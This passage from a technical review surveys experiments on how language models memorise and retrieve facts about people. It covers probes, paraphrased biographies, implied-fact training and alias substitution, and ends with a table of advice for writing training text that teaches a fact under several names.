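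Shuffling a single biography did not help, presumably because the training text still gave each person's facts in only one order. The large gains came from training on several versions of the same person's facts.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But questions and answers made up 80% of the training text in that test, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

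### Where the model keeps the fact

To find out why the memorised facts were so hard to retrieve, Allen-Zhu and Li used two probes. In the first, they ran the model on a biography, stopped just before each attribute and trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from the model's last layer. If the classifier can predict the employer before the text has given any attribute, the model has attached the employer to the name. If the classifier can predict it only near the end of the biography, the model relies on the text after the name.

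With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed around 2% until the word directly before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied this subject at this university works for Meta". A question with only the name lacks those clues.

With five shuffled wordings, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. The second probe gives the model only the full name. Across the different training sets, its accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions. Both probes also slightly change the model's input layer, so their results don't depend only on what the model had already learned, but these changes are too limited to store facts about 100,000 people.

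With one biography per person, replacing every pronoun with the full name raised the first probe's accuracy for the birth city, measured before any attribute had appeared, from 5.9% to 52.1%. With five wordings in a fixed order, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 100% for the birth city and from 5.5% to 98.1% for the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li report that repeating the name also helped the model answer questions. When the text already presented the facts in five different orders, repeating the name had no consistent effect on the first probe.

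If Mara Velling's profile reads "She works in Tromsø" after five sentences about her education, the model can learn to predict Tromsø from the details of her education. The sentence "Mara Velling works in Tromsø" instead puts her name next to the fact.

These models are tiny and were trained only on biographies. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* provides related evidence from eleven real models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Mehri and Schütze took facts the models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned the models on the labels of some places and tested them on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

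Accuracy on the new names was higher for relations where a linear probe could better read the original answer from the name before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 in every model. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the names occurred in pretraining text and the size of the data set. The link between a name and a readable fact therefore seems to matter in real models too, though this evidence is correlational and doesn't come from changing the training text.

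### Varied text about some people helps with others

Allen-Zhu and Li also added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", who had five shuffled biographies each, while the original people still had one. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities only, the model answered 86.8% of questions about the original people correctly, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

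The probes suggest that the model learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names in general. The effect depended on how closely the added text resembled the original people's biographies. It was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, and adding Wikipedia articles and books improved the model's English but not its answers about the original people.

If the training text refers to a thousand people by several names each, the model might also learn to connect the names of other people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model could use new statements linking two names after being trained on other aliases. But training on some facts in both orders did not teach models to reverse other facts, so this kind of generalization is far from guaranteed.

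None of these biography experiments tests a second name. They vary the text around the name, but the questions repeat the full name exactly. A model that scores 96.6% on "Anya Briar Forger" might score zero if the questions used a nickname. Learning a fact well under "Mara Velling" should help a model that is asked about "Kestrel" and must first recall her name, then the fact, but only if recalling the name works much like reading it.

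### Explicit names in Wikipedia text

*LMEnt* comes closer to the question because it examines how real text refers to people and things. Gottesman and colleagues labelled about 400 million mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", and then pretrained models with up to one billion weights on that text. The labels let them find every passage that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a factual question.

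The researchers counted a passage as explicit if it gave the standard names of both entities, and as implicit if it used an alias, a description or a pronoun for either. They then compared facts the largest model got right with facts it got wrong.

For facts that occurred 1 to 10 times, all the training steps contained explicit mentions, so correct and incorrect answers did not differ. For facts that occurred 10 to 1,000 times, the share of steps with explicit mentions was slightly higher for correct answers, and the gap was larger above 1,000 occurrences. The sizes of these gaps appear only in a plot.

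This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. Passages had to name both the subject and the answer explicitly, so the advantage may come from naming the answer. A passage that calls Tromsø "the city" doesn't train the model to produce the word "Tromsø", whatever it calls Mara Velling. The analysis also groups aliases with pronouns, although "Kestrel" identifies a person far more clearly than "she" does. Gottesman and colleagues recommend replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones and retraining, which would test whether the form of the name causes the difference.

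### Text that implies a fact

The biography results favour plain statements next to the name. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), found that plain statements can also teach a model too little. They invented 20 countries with capitals and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. One training set stated each fact in ten wordings. The other only implied the facts, in passages like this one:

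- London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue.
- The capital city of France is coloured green.

The cities' colours change from passage to passage, so memorising them doesn't help the model. To predict "green" in the last sentence, the model has to work out which city is the capital of France and then find that city's colour in the passage.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, stated | Llama 3 8B, implied | Llama 3 70B, stated | Llama 3 70B, implied |
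|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% | 36.2% | 95.0% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |

Models trained on either set answer direct questions equally well. But the models trained on plain statements gave the capital almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". They had learned which words go together, but not much about how they are related. Zhang and colleagues traced this kind of learning to the middle layers, and the more useful kind to the lowest third of the layers.

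The two-step scores are striking because Balesni and colleagues' models stayed at chance when they had to combine two new facts from separate documents without written reasoning. Here, the implied text forces the model to use a fact as a step towards something else, which plain statements may not do. Paris also comes before France in the passage, which may help because the model then gets some practice in the reverse direction.

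Twenty countries is a small sample, though, and a model can guess more easily among 20 animals than among hundreds of cities. The gain was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B answered 74.6% of multi-step questions correctly after training on implied facts, compared with 61.3% after training on plain statements and 27.4% with no such training.

The same method could teach a nickname:

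- Mara Velling carried the red tent, Ola Brekke the blue one and Ida Moen the green one.
- Kestrel carried the red tent.

With many such passages, each with different objects and colleagues, the model could predict "red" only by learning that Kestrel is Mara Velling. Zhang and colleagues did not try this with names, so it is only a promising idea.

### Practice questions that teach a model to ignore the name

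Fine-tuning can also make existing knowledge harder to reach. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on factual questions. Models trained on the better-known half of the facts answered new questions more accurately than models trained on the lesser-known half, by 7% on MMLU (a general knowledge test), 6% on PopQA and 4% on a third test set. Training on the better-known half alone worked as well as training on all the facts.

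Their explanation is that a model can answer a question either by using the name to recall the fact or by ignoring the name and giving a typical answer for that kind of question, such as "actor" for an occupation. If the model has learned little about the people in the practice questions, their names don't help it predict the answers, and training shifts its attention from the name to the type of question.

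They prove this for a model with one attention layer. Let $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(a)$ be the lists of numbers that represent the subject and the answer, and $W_V$ the matrix that holds what the model has memorised. The salience of a fact is

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s),$$

which measures how strongly the name alone points to the answer. The model answers wrongly when its attention to the name falls to

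$$\text{Att}_s \le \frac{d}{S(s,r,a)}$$

or below, where $d$ is a constant. If $d$ is 1, a fact with a salience of 10 survives until attention to the name drops to 0.1, but a fact with a salience of 2 is lost at 0.5. So the same shift in attention can wipe out answers about obscure people and leave those about famous people intact.

Facts under a rare nickname would probably have low salience. Pythia-12B tends to answer "actor" for unfamiliar names, as this account predicts. Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of questions about unfamiliar nicknames might therefore teach it to guess. This is an extrapolation, because Ghosal and colleagues gave each subject one name, and in their simplified model two names of one person would share nothing.

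### Memorising first and adding meaning later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the biography results in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They trained language models to memorise invented pairs such as "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross", joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. This second phase, with 50 pairs per relation and a single question wording, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on new wordings from 36% to 76%, averaged over five relations.

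In one test, a single practice question gave about 75% accuracy on new wordings for 100 book authors. More memorisation in the first phase improved results in the second, so repetition did no harm here.

The text between the name and the fact may help explain why the two studies' results differ. In these pairs, only one symbol separates the name from the fact, so the model has no birth dates or universities to rely on. The models trained on these pairs had also already learned English, whereas the biography models were trained from scratch.

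The effect on harder questions was modest. After training on some reversed facts, the model's accuracy on the reversed form of other facts rose from 0 to 26%. Without the first fact, the model answered 14% of two-step questions correctly by guessing. Its accuracy was still 14% after 5, 10 and 15 passes through the memorised pairs, then rose to 36% after 20. This is weak evidence of a trend because only the last measurement rose. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 95%.

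Wu and colleagues varied the wording of the questions and even their language, but never the subject's name.

### Substituting aliases in the training text

The most direct approach would be to rewrite the training text to use several names for each person. The model could then learn each fact separately under each name, without carrying it from one name to another. The more interesting question is whether varied names also help the model answer questions that use an alias that never appears with the fact in the training text.

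A brief search in October 2026 found only related work on other tasks. The search did not cover model-written documents about an entity, and it was much too short to rule out that someone has tested the question directly. *MLRIP* (2022) describes pretraining a military language model on text in which a program has replaced the name of a weapon or other entity with another of its names. The model is trained to judge whether both names refer to the same thing, rather than to recall facts about it.

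*Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) tests systems that match phrases in a text to entries in a database. Training with aliases made them better at matching aliases and only moderately worse at some other matches. But the systems chose from entries that included the correct one, so they did not need to recall any fact about it.

A test of alias substitution could use 1,000 invented people with three nicknames each, all linked to the person's standard name by short sentences. One model would learn every fact under the standard name, in many wordings. A second would get the same number of sentences, but they would alternate among the standard name and the first two nicknames. The experimenter would then ask both models about each person by the third nickname. If the second model did better, varying the names would have helped it retrieve facts under an alias it had never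 seen next to them. A fourth nickname, never linked to the standard name, would show how often each model guesses correctly.

Substituting names in existing text is also difficult, because the same word can refer to different things. A program that replaces every "Kestrel" with "Mara Velling" will do so even in passages about the bird. When Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia for entities by all their aliases, ignoring capital letters, as few as 27% of the passages they found were about the right entity. With the labels in *LMEnt*, at least 97% were.

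### What to write when adding a fact

The table applies these findings to Mara Velling. "Tested" means an experiment changed the training text and measured the effect, though not necessarily with aliases.

| Advice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State each fact in several wordings and orders | "Mara Velling works in Tromsø", "Tromsø is where Mara Velling works" | Tested with one name, in small models |
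| Repeat the name instead of using a pronoun | "Mara Velling" in every sentence, not "she" | Tested with one name, in small models |
| Add questions and answers in the same training run | "Where does Mara Velling work? Tromsø" | Tested with one name, in small models |
| Practise on facts the model knows well | Questions about famous glaciologists | Tested with one name, in models with 7 billion weights |
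| Write the link in both orders, in short sentences | "Kestrel is Mara Velling", "Mara Velling is known as Kestrel" | Tested for recalling the link, not for using it to reach a new fact |
| State important facts under every name | "Kestrel works in Tromsø" | Follows from how models learn facts, but bypasses alias transfer |
| Write passages that imply the link | Kestrel and the red tent | Tested for capitals and animals, not for aliases |
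| Vary the names to help with unused aliases | Facts under two nicknames, a question under a third | Untested, as far as the brief search shows |

Paraphrases also made a large difference in Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments, which gives the first piece of advice some support beyond the biographies.

Stating each fact under every name is the safest choice if there are few names. Ten facts in five wordings take 50 sentences under one name and 150 under three. Each new alias adds another 50, and the text still won't cover a name that nobody thought of.

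If the names are known in advance, a table can avoid the problem by replacing each alias with the standard name before the question reaches the model. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) compares an exact table of aliases with adding the aliases to each place's description, in a search system for places. With new aliases added to the descriptions, the system ranked the right place first for 64% of them, up from 18%. The table achieved 94%. That system searches documents and doesn't recall facts from a model's weights, but a table would work the same way in front of a language model. It would still need a rule for questions that use an alias in its ordinary sense, such as questions about actual kestrels.
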